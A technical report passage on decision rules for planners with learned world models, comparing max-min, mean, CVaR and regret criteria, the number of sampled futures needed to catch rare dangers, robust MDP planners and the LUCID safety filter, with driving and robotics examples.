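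The policy decoder learns by imitation, so every plan in the table resembles something the recorded controllers did. The planner can do better than any one of them by switching styles at the right moments, but it can't produce a manoeuvre that none of them attempted. Imitation also tends to keep the rollouts near situations the recordings cover, which gives some protection against model error.

### The return beyond the horizon

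In NoCrash, a set of urban driving tasks in the simulator CARLA, the planner acts five times per second, so a horizon of five steps covers about one second. Anything that happens later affects the table only through a single number, the predicted remaining return.

The estimate can easily make up most of a plan's score. If rewards are steady and the run is long, the first five steps contribute 1 − γ^5 of the discounted return. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, that is about 5%, and the other 95% comes from the estimate. The predicted rewards will reflect a collision during those five steps, but only the estimate will reflect the danger of ending them too close to the car in front.

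The world decoder learned the estimate from the later rewards in the recorded runs. Each cell of the table therefore scores following plan i for one second and then driving as the recorded controllers did from similar positions. Suppose that, of the controllers that were close behind another car at full speed, half backed off and earned another 60, while half crashed and earned −40. The estimate for that position is 10. A planner that always backs off would earn 60 from there, so the table undervalues by 50 every plan that leads to that position.

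The error can also make a plan look better than it is. A rollout may end in a state that the recordings hardly cover, where the estimate is an extrapolation and could be far too high. Trajectory Transformer depends on the same kind of estimate. SPLT's minimum over futures offers only weak protection against overestimates, since all the cells in a plan's row may share the error.

The planner treats chance events after the horizon differently from those before it. The estimate of the remaining return averages over whatever happened later in the recordings, so on its own it reflects the mean outcome, not the worst case. The world code can restore part of the worst case. In training, the code helps predict the remaining return as well as the next state, so a code associated with braking can lower the estimate even when the braking comes after the horizon, provided it falls within the stretch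 that the encoder reads.

Villaflor's later planner computes rewards from the predicted positions with a hand-written formula, without a learned estimate of this kind. The formula gives collisions a weight of 20 and puts smaller weights on lane keeping, speed and red lights. A plan's score therefore no longer depends on how the recorded drivers would have continued, but it also excludes the plan's consequences after the last predicted step.

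### Can luck leak into a policy code?

The policy encoder reads the same segment as the world encoder, so the policy code could also record whether the lead car braked. A plan would then represent both a way of driving and favorable behavior by the lead car.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection against SPLT by name. The divergence term limits how much information a code can carry, but it doesn't distinguish between the agent's own choices and the environment's randomness. The paper argues that with β at 1 or above, the code carries too little information to produce varied behaviour, while with β below 1, as in SPLT, it may carry information about chance events that the policy can't reproduce.

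The five-state example shows the harm this can do. A simpler planner might use a single code with four values, one for each outcome, and score each value by the average return of the recorded runs that received it. The value for "a1, then 10" scores 10, so the planner selects it and takes a1, even though a1 returns 0 on average. Decision Transformer makes the same mistake when the user requests a return of 10.

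Yang and colleagues' remedy is a constraint on the encoder. For every history and action in the data, they require

MI(r_t ; z | history, s_t, a_t) = 0 and MI(s_(t+1) ; z | history, s_t, a_t) = 0,

where MI is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Once the history and the current action are known, in other words, the code must be of no further help in predicting the reward or the next state. To enforce this, they train an additional network to recognise the true reward and next state with the help of the code, and penalise the encoder to the extent that the code helps. In the five-state example, the code could still separate a1 from a2 but not 10 from −10. The two remaining values would score 0 and 5, and the planner would take a2.

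They also prove that, under this constraint, the average return predicted for a code equals the average return the policy earns with it. The proof assumes that the networks are perfectly trained and that transitions in the recordings have the same probabilities as in the real environment.

SPLT imposes no such constraint, and its objectives don't prevent the leak. But its table makes the leak much less harmful than it is for a planner with one code. Suppose SPLT's policy code also had a value meaning "a1, then 10". The policy decoder could use that value only to produce the action a1. The world decoder never receives the policy code, and it scores a1 against every future, including the one that returns −10. The row's worst case is therefore −10, and the planner correctly takes a2. The leak would still waste one of only four policy codes on a duplicate plan.

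Yang and colleagues compared their method with a single-code VAE, not with SPLT, so their experiments don't show how often SPLT has this problem. In FrozenLake, a grid world where the agent slips on ice, they recorded 100 runs that mixed a trained policy's actions with random ones. When 70% of the actions were random, the single-code VAE and Decision Transformer did little better than plain imitation, while their constrained method still learned reasonable behaviour.

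Leakage should also be small when the recorded controllers knew no more than the agent does, because a controller that can't foresee the braking can't act on it. Given the states so far and the controller's style, the lead car's next move then contains no information about the follower's current action, so storing that move in the policy encoder's output wouldn't improve prediction.

This argument fails if the recorded drivers knew more than the agent can observe. Villaflor's driving data came from autopilots with privileged access to the simulator, and human drivers notice things that a list of positions and speeds leaves out. Suppose that such drivers slow down before the lead car brakes and hold their speed only when the road will stay clear. The policy code for holding speed is then correlated with a clear road, and the world decoder can learn to predict a clear road from it, although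 holding speed doesn't cause one. The cell for "hold speed, lead car brakes", on which the max-min rule most depends, would have almost no recordings behind it. Yang and colleagues' constraint would not repair this, since the transitions in the recordings would not match what happens when the agent acts on its own information.

### Leakage into the world code

The world code can go wrong in the opposite way, by encoding the effects of the agent's actions. Henaff and colleagues found signs of this in their highway model. Their decoder received the car's actions directly, yet its predictions responded less to those actions than they should have. This was probably because the latent variable, which the encoder had inferred from the next state, already contained the actions' effects.

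To address this, they replaced the encoder's latent variable with a random draw from the prior in a fixed proportion of training examples. A random draw contains no information about the actions, so the decoder has to learn their effects from the actions themselves. The share of test drives that reached the end of the road without a crash rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, but this 3-point gain is no larger than the variation reported for the better model. The stronger evidence is that a driving policy performed much worse when they trained it with latent variables inferred from recordings instead of random ones.

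SPLT may be more exposed to this problem. Henaff and colleagues drew a new latent variable at every step, and they suggest that the absorbed effects partly cancelled out over a sequence. SPLT keeps its code fixed until the horizon, so the effects cannot cancel out in this way.

The remaining return adds a further incentive because it depends on how the recorded driver went on to drive, and this information is available to the world encoder but not to the world decoder. A world code may therefore come to represent "the follower drives recklessly from here on" as easily as "the lead car brakes", since both predict a low return. The minimum over futures would then penalise a plan for bad driving that the agent would not do.

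The policy code should therefore contain nothing about chance events once the actions are known, and the world code should contain nothing about the agent's choices. A builder can check both on held-out recordings. To test the policy code, the builder takes segments that begin alike and contain similar actions, and checks whether the code predicts the lead car's braking better than the overall braking rate does. To test the world code, the builder holds it fixed and varies the plan. If the predicted gap to the lead car hardly changes between tailgating and hanging back, the code probably encodes the follower's behaviour.

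### Listing futures and drawing them

SPLT can list all its futures because a single code of a few bits describes everything around the agent. Listing them all becomes impractical when each vehicle has its own code. Villaflor's later planner gives every vehicle one of eight modes and tracks up to 100 vehicles, which allows about 10^90 combinations. It still tries all eight modes for its own car, but for each one it samples eight futures from the learned probabilities of each vehicle's modes and averages the results.

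Whether the planner lists futures or draws them at random affects which dangers appear in the table. A random draw includes a future about as often as the model expects it to happen, so a rare accident is usually missing. With SPLT's list, any future with its own code appears in every table, and under the max-min rule it can determine which plan is chosen, however rare it is.

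## Choosing how many futures to imagine and how much the worst should count

If one rare future can decide which plan wins, a designer has to choose which futures to include in the table and how much each one counts. A made-up example shows the effect of both choices. A car is following another, and its planner can choose among three plans. In future A the lead car speeds away, in B it keeps its speed, in C it brakes gently, and in D it brakes hard. Here, unlike in SPLT, each future has a known probability.

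| Plan | A (45%) | B (40%) | C (10%) | D (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push ahead | 12 | 10 | 4 | −40 |
| Follow | 9 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Hang back | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

### What each rule chooses

| Plan | Best | Mean | CVaR at 15% | CVaR at 5% | Worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push ahead | 12 | 7.80 | −10.67 | −40 | −40 | 45 |
| Follow | 9 | 8.45 | 5.33 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Hang back | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

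The max-max rule picks "push ahead", the mean rule picks "follow", and the max-min rule picks "hang back". Hanging back lowers the average return by 3.45 compared with following, but returns 5 instead of 2 in one run out of twenty. The mean rule already avoids the −40, so the extra caution helps very little in this table.

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, lies between the mean and the minimum. It is the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. The worst 15% here consists of C and D, so push ahead scores

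(0.05 × −40 + 0.10 × 4) / 0.15 = −10.67.

Follow scores 5.33 and narrowly beats hang back. At 5%, only D counts, and hang back wins. The better choice changes at 12.5%. CVaR equals the mean at 100% and approaches the worst case as the fraction shrinks towards zero, so a designer can set any degree of caution in between.

The minimax regret rule compares each plan with the best plan for the same future. If D happens, the best available return is 5, so push ahead has a regret of 45 and follow has a regret of 3. The rule picks the plan with the smallest maximum regret, which is follow. It needs no probabilities, but its choice can depend on plans that nobody would use. Suppose we add a "pull over" plan that returns 15 in D and 0 otherwise. The largest regret is now 13 for follow, 12 for pull over and 10 for hang back, so the rule switches from follow to hang back. The new plan wouldn't affect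 the max-min choice, because its worst case is 0.

### Codes without probabilities

SPLT doesn't assign probabilities to futures, so it gives a future that happens in 1% of runs the same weight as one that happens in half of them.

If some of D's probability moves to A, the mean rule switches from follow to push ahead once D falls below about 3.6%. At 1%, push ahead has an average return of 9.88, which is 4.88 more than hang back. The max-min rule still picks hang back, and would do so even if D happened once in a million runs.

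An unweighted average over the codes can't replace the mean rule either. With one code per future, it gives D a weight of 25% instead of 5%, so Push ahead scores −3.5 although its true average is 7.8.

The list may also leave out rare futures, because the training objective averages over the recordings. A future that appears in 1% of them contributes little to the loss, so the encoder may not assign it a code. Adding bits makes the list longer, and each new future either lowers a plan's worst case or leaves it unchanged.

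A builder could estimate the missing probabilities by training a model to predict them from the recent history, much as Villaflor's later planner does for its mean rule. This would be better than counting how often the encoder assigns each code to recorded segments, because the counts average over all situations, and hard braking is less likely on an empty road than in a queue. With the predicted probabilities, the planner could compute CVaR or ignore codes whose probability is below a chosen threshold.

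### Drawing eight futures at random

Drawing futures at random brings the probabilities back in. Suppose the planner draws eight futures independently, tests all three plans on the same eight, and applies the max-min rule. The result depends only on the worst future among them:

- If D is among the eight, the worst returns are −40, 2 and 5, and the planner picks hang back.
- If C is there but D isn't, they are 4, 7 and 5, and it picks follow.
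- If neither is there, push ahead returns at least 10, and it beats follow's 9.

The chance of missing D in eight draws is 0.95^8 = 0.66, and the chance of missing both C and D is 0.85^8 = 0.27. Although max-min planning is meant to guard against the worst case, the planner therefore picks push ahead, the most dangerous plan, with probability 0.27. It picks follow with probability 0.66 − 0.27 = 0.39 and hang back with probability 1 − 0.66 = 0.34.

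The same calculation works for other numbers of draws. The last two columns give the average return and the chance of a −40, over both the draws and the actual future.

| Draws | Push ahead | Follow | Hang back | Average return | Chance of −40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% | 5% | 7.73 | 4.3% |
| 4 | 52% | 29% | 19% | 7.47 | 2.6% |
| 8 | 27% | 39% | 34% | 7.11 | 1.4% |
| 16 | 7% | 37% | 56% | 6.47 | 0.4% |
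| 32 | 1% | 19% | 81% | 5.66 | 0.03% |
| 59 | under 0.1% | 5% | 95% | 5.17 | under 0.001% |

More draws make the planner safer but lower its average return. However many draws it takes, it never picks "follow", the plan with the highest average return, much more than 40% of the time. With few draws it tends to miss the dangerous future, D, and with many it tends to find D and choose "hang back" instead.

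The mean rule is also unreliable with small samples. With eight draws it picks push ahead about 65% of the time, because push ahead usually has the higher average when D is missing from the sample. The rule would therefore average about 8.0, with a 3% chance of −40. The max-min rule more than halves that risk in this example but lowers the average return by about 0.9.

A planner that draws new futures at every step can miss D at any of them. If the situation stays the same for ten decisions, the eight-draw planner has a 96% chance of choosing to push ahead at least once. It may also keep switching between plans, which none of the scores account for. Reusing the same random numbers reduces the switching, but if those numbers miss D, the planner will keep missing it. SPLT's fixed list avoids this random variation because the same history always gives the same table.

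### How many draws are enough

An event of probability e is missing from N independent draws with probability

(1 − e)^N.

To keep this below δ, the planner needs

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e),

which is roughly ln(1/δ)/e when e is small. For a 95% chance of seeing the event, that is about 3/e. A 5% event takes 59 draws, a 1% event takes 299, and an event of one in a thousand takes 2,995. Eight draws provide the same assurance only for events with a probability of at least 31%.

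This calculation applies to one plan chosen in advance. A planner that compares several plans and picks the one with the highest score favours plans whose bad futures it missed, which is the optimizer's curse again. Suppose each of 16 plans has a 5% chance of its own disaster, and the planner draws 59 futures separately for each plan. The chance of missing any particular disaster is just under 5%, but the chance of missing at least one of the 16 is 55%, and a plan whose disaster was missed is likely to score highest.

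The fix is to add up the chances of failure. For each of M plans, the probability that all N draws miss its worst e share of outcomes is at most (1 − e)^N. The probability that this happens to any of them is therefore at most

M (1 − e)^N.

If the bound is 0.05, we can be 95% confident that the chosen plan will do worse than its score in at most a fraction e of futures. For e = 0.05, this takes 86 draws with 4 plans and 113 draws with 16. The number of draws grows only with the logarithm of the number of plans, M, so guarding against rarer events adds far more draws than comparing more plans does.

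Control engineers use the same idea in the scenario approach. Calafiore and Campi, in *The scenario approach to robust control design* (2006), gave a bound on how many random samples a designer needs when a design should withstand nearly all possible conditions. The designer draws N conditions and finds the best design that copes with all of them. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, state a sharper result for convex problems, where a mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. If the problem has d adjustable numbers and

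N ≥ (2/e) × (ln(1/β) + d),

then with probability at least 1 − β the design fails in at most a fraction e of conditions. This comes from a tighter formula,

Σ_(i=0)^(d−1) C(N, i) e^i (1 − e)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. If d is 1, the sum has a single term, (1 − e)^N. That is the case of one fixed plan, where the only number left to find is the score it can guarantee. A planner choosing from a list of policies doesn't have a convex problem, so it needs the bound with M instead.

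Raising the confidence requires few extra samples in these formulas because β appears only inside a logarithm. Campi and colleagues design a filter that cancels noise in a system with uncertain parameters. The filter has three adjustable numbers, and for e = 0.01 and β = 10^(−10) they need 5,206 samples. It keeps the variance of the output below 1.16 in all but 1% of the possible systems. On the system that the designers consider most typical, the variance is about 0.12 by their formula, compared with 0 for a filter designed for that system alone.

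In practice, such bounds often require far more samples than necessary. Calafiore and Dabbene's *Average and Worst-Case Techniques in Convex Optimization with Stochastic Uncertainty* (2005) uses an older bound that requires 386 samples to limit failures to 10% with 99.9% confidence. The resulting solution failed in only 0.5% of cases. The newer formula would require 219 samples. For optimizing the average on the same problem, the corresponding bound requires 3,115,043 samples, partly because it grows with 1/e² rather than 1/e. Fewer than 100,000 were enough in their experiment.

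*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) still uses the scenario approach. Each of its scenarios is a disturbance sampled over the whole planning horizon, which is close to what this report calls a future. But all these guarantees apply only to the distribution that produced the samples. If a learned model gives hard braking a probability of 0.1% when the true figure is 5%, 59 draws will probably include no hard braking. The formulas don't apply to SPLT's codes, because the planner lists them instead of sampling them.

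### The number of draws is also a degree of caution

*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) points out that N is the only tuning parameter in the scenario approach. In a max-min planner, N therefore determines both how likely the sampled futures are to include a danger and how pessimistic the planner's scores are.

A short derivation shows how. Let q(u) be the plan's quantile function, so that q(0.05) is the return that it falls below 5% of the time. Drawing a random return is the same as drawing a number U evenly between 0 and 1 and reading off q(U). Because q never decreases, the lowest of N returns belongs to the lowest of N such numbers. That lowest number exceeds u only if all N do, which has probability (1 − u)^N. Its density is therefore N(1 − u)^(N−1), and

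E[lowest of N returns] = ∫₀¹ q(u) × N(1 − u)^(N−1) du.

The expected worst return among N sampled futures is a weighted average of all the plan's possible returns. With N = 1, every outcome has a weight of 1, so the expected score is the mean return. With N = 8, the worst outcomes have a weight of about 8 and the median outcome has a weight of 0.06. On average, the worst of 8 draws lies at the 11th percentile, and the worst of 59 lies below the 2nd.

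In *New Measures for Performance Evaluation*, Cherny and Madan (2009) rate investments by how well they hold up under "stressed sampling", which gives bad outcomes extra weight. One of their measures, MINVAR, is based on this quantity, the expected minimum of several draws, and an investment's rating depends on how many draws one can take before that minimum falls below zero. Push ahead does badly by this test, since its expected worst return is 1.6 with three draws and −0.9 with four. The expected worst returns of hang back and follow never fall below zero.

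Bielecki, Cialenco and Liu (2023) show in *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures and dynamic performance measures* that MINVAR, the expected worst of N draws, equals an average of CVaRs at different fractions, weighted by a beta distribution with parameters 2 and N − 1. The average fraction is 2/(N + 1), which is 22% for eight draws and 3.3% for 59. A designer who samples enough futures to have a good chance of seeing a 5% event may therefore get something like a 3.3% CVaR, even if they would never have chosen one.

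In the worked example, the expected worst of eight draws is −9.17 for push ahead, 5.86 for follow and 5 for hang back. Ranking the plans by their expected worst draw puts follow first for up to 11 draws and hang back first from 12 onwards. But a planner that takes one batch of eight ranks them by the worst draw in that batch, which is a noisy estimate of the expected worst, so it picks follow only 39% of the time.

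A planner can draw many futures and control its caution separately by scoring each plan with something less extreme than the minimum. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) does this for model error by sampling N possible models and using the k-th smallest of their predicted values. The paper proves that this value estimate never falls as k increases and never rises as N increases. If k equals N, the method uses the largest value, so more samples make it more optimistic.

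Using the second-worst of eight futures would be a poor choice in the worked example, though. The planner would pick "push ahead" 66% of the time, because a single appearance of D would no longer rule that action out. With so few draws, making the planner less cautious also makes it ignore evidence of real danger.

It is better to draw, say, 400 futures and average each plan's worst 60 returns, which estimates CVaR at 15%. The chance of missing D is then about one in a billion. The planner picks follow more than 80% of the time. Otherwise it nearly always picks hang back, because D happened to appear more often than its probability implies. This requires fifty times as many rollouts as drawing eight futures.

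### Why max and min cannot change places

The max-min rule has to commit to a plan before it knows the future. Reversing the order gives a different problem:

min_j max_i R_ij.

Reversing the max and min means finding the best plan for each future separately and then taking the lowest of those returns. Suppose a pedestrian in the road will jump either left or right, and the car must swerve at the same moment. Swerving in the opposite direction from the pedestrian returns 10, and swerving in the same direction returns −50. Each plan has a worst case of −50, so the max-min value is −50. In the reversed problem, the car always swerves away from the pedestrian, so the value is 10.

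The reversed order never gives a lower value. For any plan i and future j, the plan's worst return is at most R_ij, which is at most the best return any plan gets in future j. The gap between the two orders comes from foresight that the planner doesn't have.

In the driving example both orders happen to give 5, because D has the lowest best return and hang back is the best plan there. The mistake is easier to see with averages. If the planner could choose after learning the future, it would push ahead in A and B, follow in C and hang back in D, for an average of 10.35. The best single plan averages 8.45. A planner that can't learn the future before choosing shouldn't count on the extra 1.9. A programmer can make this mistake by optimising a separate plan for each sampled future and averaging the returns.

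By von Neumann's theorem, the gap disappears when the two players may choose at random. If the car swerves left or right with equal probability, it averages −20 whichever way the pedestrian jumps, which is the best average it can guarantee. SPLT doesn't randomise, and a designer might reasonably object to a car that chooses its swerve at random.

Reacting to a future once it has begun to show, as SPLT's plans do, requires no foresight.

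### One future for the whole horizon, or a new worst case at each step

SPLT keeps the world code fixed over the horizon, so its worst case is a single complete future. Many robust planners instead pick a new worst case at every step, which can change the result considerably.

Suppose following closely earns 10 per step and hanging back earns 8, but the close follower loses 6 each time the lead car taps its brakes. The recordings never contain more than one tap in five steps. If the imagined futures resemble the recordings, the worst case over five steps is 44 for following closely and 40 for hanging back, so the planner follows closely. If the worst case can include a tap at every step, the total for following closely drops to 20, and the planner hangs back.

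The right planner depends on how the taps are related. If they were independent, each with a probability of 10%, five in a row would happen once in 100,000 stretches, so planning for that would be excessive. But two or more would happen in 8% of stretches, and eight world codes can't cover all 32 possible patterns. Fixed futures are better suited to dangers that persist, such as another driver's intention to turn, than to many small independent shocks.

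The same difference appears when the planner draws futures at random. If each of two steps gains or loses 1 with equal probability, the expected total for the worse of two complete futures is −0.75. Taking the worse of two draws separately at each step gives an expected −0.5 per step, or −1 in total.

Bielecki and colleagues study this mismatch as a problem of time consistency. A risk measure is strongly time consistent if two plans that are certain to look equally good tomorrow also look equally good today. A planner needs this property to work backwards from the end, one step at a time, and get the same answer as it would by scoring whole futures. The mean and the minimum over every possible outcome both have it. Bielecki and colleagues note that the mean is the only measure with this property in the family they study, which includes CVaR and the expected worst of N draws. A planner that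 scores whole futures with either of these may therefore choose a plan now and abandon it a step later, although nothing unexpected has happened.

### Robust Markov decision processes

The standard theory of step-by-step worst cases is the robust Markov decision process. The planner has a learned model of the transition probabilities and assumes that the truth lies within some distance ρ of it. The value of a state is then

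V(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ min_P E_P[V(s′)] ],

where P ranges over all the distributions within that distance. At each step the planner picks the best action, and the world picks the worst permitted probabilities.

A robust Markov decision process takes its minimum over probabilities, while SPLT takes its minimum over events. The robust process averages over chance and, like Wald's criterion, is pessimistic about model error. In the worked example, let ρ be the amount of probability that can shift from good futures to bad ones. With ρ = 0.05, the value of push ahead falls from 7.8 to 5.2, while that of follow falls only from 8.45 to 8.1. Hang back would not become the best choice until ρ reached 0.49.

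Over several steps this moderate pessimism can still become extreme, because the usual theory lets the model vary independently for each state and action. This assumption, called rectangularity, makes the calculation manageable, but it also allows the model to be wrong in the most damaging way everywhere at once. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) call worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary. They prefer to average over the set of possible models, and mention methods that focus on a chosen quantile of that set.

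### Robust Sparse Sampling

Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, turn this theory into a planner that works from samples. Their Robust Sparse Sampling builds a tree from the current state:

1. For each action, draw C next states from the learned model.
2. Repeat this from every state drawn, down to a depth of H steps.
3. Working back from the end, estimate each action's future value by sorting its C sampled values, dropping the best fraction ρ, adding up the rest and dividing by C.
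4. Add the immediate reward to the discounted result, and take the action with the highest total.

Step 3, a simple reading of their formula, computes CVaR at the level 1 − ρ and multiplies it by 1 − ρ. With 50 samples and ρ = 0.2, the planner drops the ten best values and divides the sum of the other 40 by 50. In effect, it replaces the ten best outcomes with a failure worth 0, the lowest possible value. This failure counts even if it is never sampled, so the planner has some protection against dangers that the model never generates, whereas the max-min rule over sampled futures has none.

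Shazman and colleagues prove that the planner's policy comes within any chosen error of the best robust value if C and H are large enough. With four actions, γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.2 and an allowed error of 0.3, on a scale where returns can reach 10, their formulas give a depth H of 22 and a C of about 390 million samples per action at every node. Computation grows exponentially with depth. But the required number of samples doesn't depend on the number of states, so the method can handle continuous states.

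The experiments used much smaller trees. In FrozenLake, the grid world with slippery ice, the agent moved in the intended direction with a probability of only 0.4. The planner's model overstated this probability by ρ next to the holes and was correct elsewhere. With 50 samples and a depth of 3, a full tree still has 8 million endings per decision. These are the average returns over 1,000 runs, compared with ordinary Sparse Sampling, which averages over the draws:

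| Model error ρ | Robust | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.177 | 0.172 |
| 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.123 |
| 0.3 | 0.145 | 0.109 |
| 0.6 | 0.118 | 0.080 |

The difference at ρ = 0.1 is well within the standard error of 0.011, but robust planning has a clear benefit at the larger model errors. It still earned less than the 0.249 that the ordinary planner earned with the true model.

The second test was CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. Both planners used the same model, which underestimated the noise in a narrow zone of the track. When the true noise was low, the robust planner did worse than the ordinary one. As the noise increased, the robust planner's return hardly changed, and it eventually overtook the ordinary planner.

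The robust planner had considerable help in these experiments. Shazman and colleagues used the pessimistic calculation only in states where they knew the model was wrong, and they assume the size of the error, ρ, is known in advance. Someone with only recorded data would have to estimate both ρ and which states the model gets wrong. Shazman and colleagues list the need to know ρ among the method's limitations, along with its exponential complexity and the excess caution caused by rectangularity.

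### Robust Monte Carlo planning

Monte Carlo tree search avoids building the whole tree by spending most of its simulations on promising actions. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) adapt it to plan for the worst case in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*. At each state it visits, their planner counts which next states follow each action, then values the action under the worst probabilities within a distance ρ of the observed frequencies. They prove that the expected error at the root shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n simulations, the same rate as for ordinary tree search. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many simulations. The proof doesn't specify how the error depends on the number of states and actions or the depth of the tree, so users can't work out from it how many simulations a particular problem needs.

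One test is a gambling problem in which a player bets towards a target sum. When the model's estimated chance of winning a bet was 50% or more, the ordinary planner staked everything on one large bet, and it failed badly if the true chance was lower. The robust versions made smaller bets in sequence and lost less when the model was wrong.

They also tested three measures of the distance between distributions on FrozenLake. Total variation is the amount of probability moved, Wasserstein distance also counts how far it moves, and chi-squared distance depends on relative changes in probability. All the planners below assumed a 30% chance of slipping, and the figures are success rates.

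| Planner | True chance 10% | True chance 30% | True chance 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Total variation | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| Chi-squared | 55% | 35% | 18% |
| Wasserstein | 58% | 32% | 20% |

In the middle column, the model is correct, yet two of the robust planners still succeed at least three times as often as the ordinary one. This is surprising because, with a correct model and enough search, a planner that maximises the average return should be hard to beat on a task where return depends on reaching the goal. The ordinary planner's 10% success rate suggests that its search was far from finished, so some of the gain may come from the robust calculation guiding a short search better. Dam and colleagues suggest that planning for uncertainty leads to more conservative and reliable decisions, but this result is weak evidence that pessimism itself helps when the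 model is right.

The gap between the robust planners is also hard to interpret. Dam and colleagues set ρ to 0.5 for all three, but 0.5 means something different on each scale. Total variation may have done worse because it suits this problem poorly, or because this setting made its worst case too severe or too mild. A designer who replaces N with ρ still has to find out how cautious a given value of ρ makes the planner.

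## Keeping the imagined worst case plausible

A set of imagined futures can leave out a real danger or include an impossible one. Either fault would change the result in the earlier table of four ways to follow a lead car, where hanging back won with a worst case of 65. If the model had never learned that lead cars brake hard, that column would be missing and following closely would win by 67 to 66, although it crashes when the lead car brakes hard. If the model instead kept that column but added a fifth future in which the lead car jumps 20 metres backwards, and every plan except crawling returned −30 there, the planner would choose to crawl.

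Hanging back would still have a higher unweighted average over the five columns than crawling, at 56 to 50. But the max-min rule can reject every good plan in the table because of one impossible future.

### How the minimum finds the model's mistakes

Optimising a policy inside a learned model favours plans that the model overrates. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes call this form of the optimizer's curse model exploitation in *RAMBO-RL* (2022). Minimising over futures instead picks out situations where the model is wrongly pessimistic.

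Suppose one imagined step in a thousand contains a glitch that ends in a crash. Ten futures of 50 steps each contain 500 steps, so a perfectly safe plan has a 39% chance of including at least one imaginary crash. Drawing more futures helps catch missed dangers, but it also brings in more glitches. A program that searches for the worst future by gradient descent finds glitches even faster.

### LUCID: an adversary with limits

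In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) try to control both faults at once. Their example is a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. Whether the egg lands the right way up depends partly on how oily the spatula is, which the cameras can't see.

The robot's world model compresses camera images into a latent state z, a list of numbers, and predicts a probability distribution f over the next latent state for each action. An engineer can set sensible limits on wind or friction, but the numbers in z have no comparable physical meaning. A value of z that represents a possible scene may be close to one that represents an impossible scene.

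Their method, LUCID, lets an adversary replace f with a worse distribution f_d, subject to two limits:

KL(f_d ‖ f) ≤ ε_KL

P(score(z′) > ε_OOD) ≤ α

The first limit keeps f_d close to the model's prediction, f. With a finite list of outcomes, if f_d makes an outcome of probability p certain, its divergence from f is ln(1/p), which is 0.69 for a coin toss and 4.6 for a 1% event. Giving any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under f makes the divergence infinite, so the adversary can raise the probability of dangers the model already predicts but can't add new ones.

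A second limit, an out-of-distribution test, is needed because learned models also give some probability to nonsense. A separate network, trained on latent states from the recordings, gives high scores to unfamiliar states, and the adversary is only rarely allowed to produce a state that scores above the threshold.

Seo and Bajcsy set both thresholds by conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For the first threshold it works like this:

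1. Take n recorded trajectories that played no part in training.
2. At each step, measure the KL divergence between what the encoder infers after seeing the next image and what the model predicted beforehand.
3. Keep the largest value from each trajectory and sort these n values.
4. Set ε_KL to the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

If a new trajectory comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its largest value is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so all its transitions fall within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. With 1,000 trajectories and α = 0.01, as in the first experiment below, k is 991. With 50 trajectories, the number available for the real robot, the lowest miss rate the formula supports is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

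This guarantee covers only one of the two faults. It ensures that the set contains most real transitions, but a set that contained everything would also pass. Excluding impossible futures depends on choosing the smallest threshold that passes and on how well the scoring network separates them from possible ones. The guarantee is also an average over situations, so a set could cover 99% of trajectories and miss exactly those with an oily spatula.

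The adversary itself is a small network that shifts the mean and spread of the model's prediction. It trains against a safety value,

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a min_(f_d) E[V(z′)] },

where ℓ(z) is negative if z is a failure and positive otherwise. A positive V means that the robot can avoid failure from here whatever the adversary does within its limits. The result is a safety filter: it lets another controller's action through while the predicted value is positive, and otherwise substitutes the safest action it knows. In training, the limits are penalties rather than hard constraints, so the adversary can overstep them slightly.

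### LUCID against the worst of ten samples

Seo and Bajcsy first tested the filter on a simulated car that moves at 1 metre per second and must stay out of a circle. In one version the steering randomly flips between left and right, and in the other random disturbances shift the car's position. They could calculate exactly which states are unsafe under the worst disturbance, and ran each filter on 1,000 trajectories, half of which would fail under that disturbance.

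The nominal filter uses the model's average prediction. The worst-of-N filter draws ten next states from the model and uses the least safe. The CVaR filters use four different fractions. All figures are percentages.

| Filter | Flips: safe states flagged | Flips: unsafe states missed | Flips: failures | Position: safe states flagged | Position: unsafe states missed | Position: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
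| Nominal | 0.6 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 33.7 | 21.8 |
| Worst of 10 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 16.2 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| CVaR 5% | 1.7 | 9.5 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| CVaR 10% | 1.2 | 11.8 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| CVaR 20% | 1.0 | 13.5 | 6.2 | 1.1 | 13.5 | 13.4 |
| CVaR 50% | 0.7 | 16.3 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 17.5 | 19.7 |
| LUCID | 3.7 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 |

LUCID had the fewest failures in both versions. Seo and Bajcsy attribute the gap to the fact that a handful of samples can miss bad but plausible outcomes. That explanation doesn't fit the table well, because worst-of-N missed fewer unsafe states than any other filter. With position disturbances, it mostly erred by flagging safe states as unsafe, which it did for 16.2% of them, compared with 2.3% for LUCID. More likely, some of its samples were implausible, and taking the minimum carried them from step to step. Its extra failures probably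 came from the escape manoeuvres it learned, since it missed fewer unsafe states than LUCID did.

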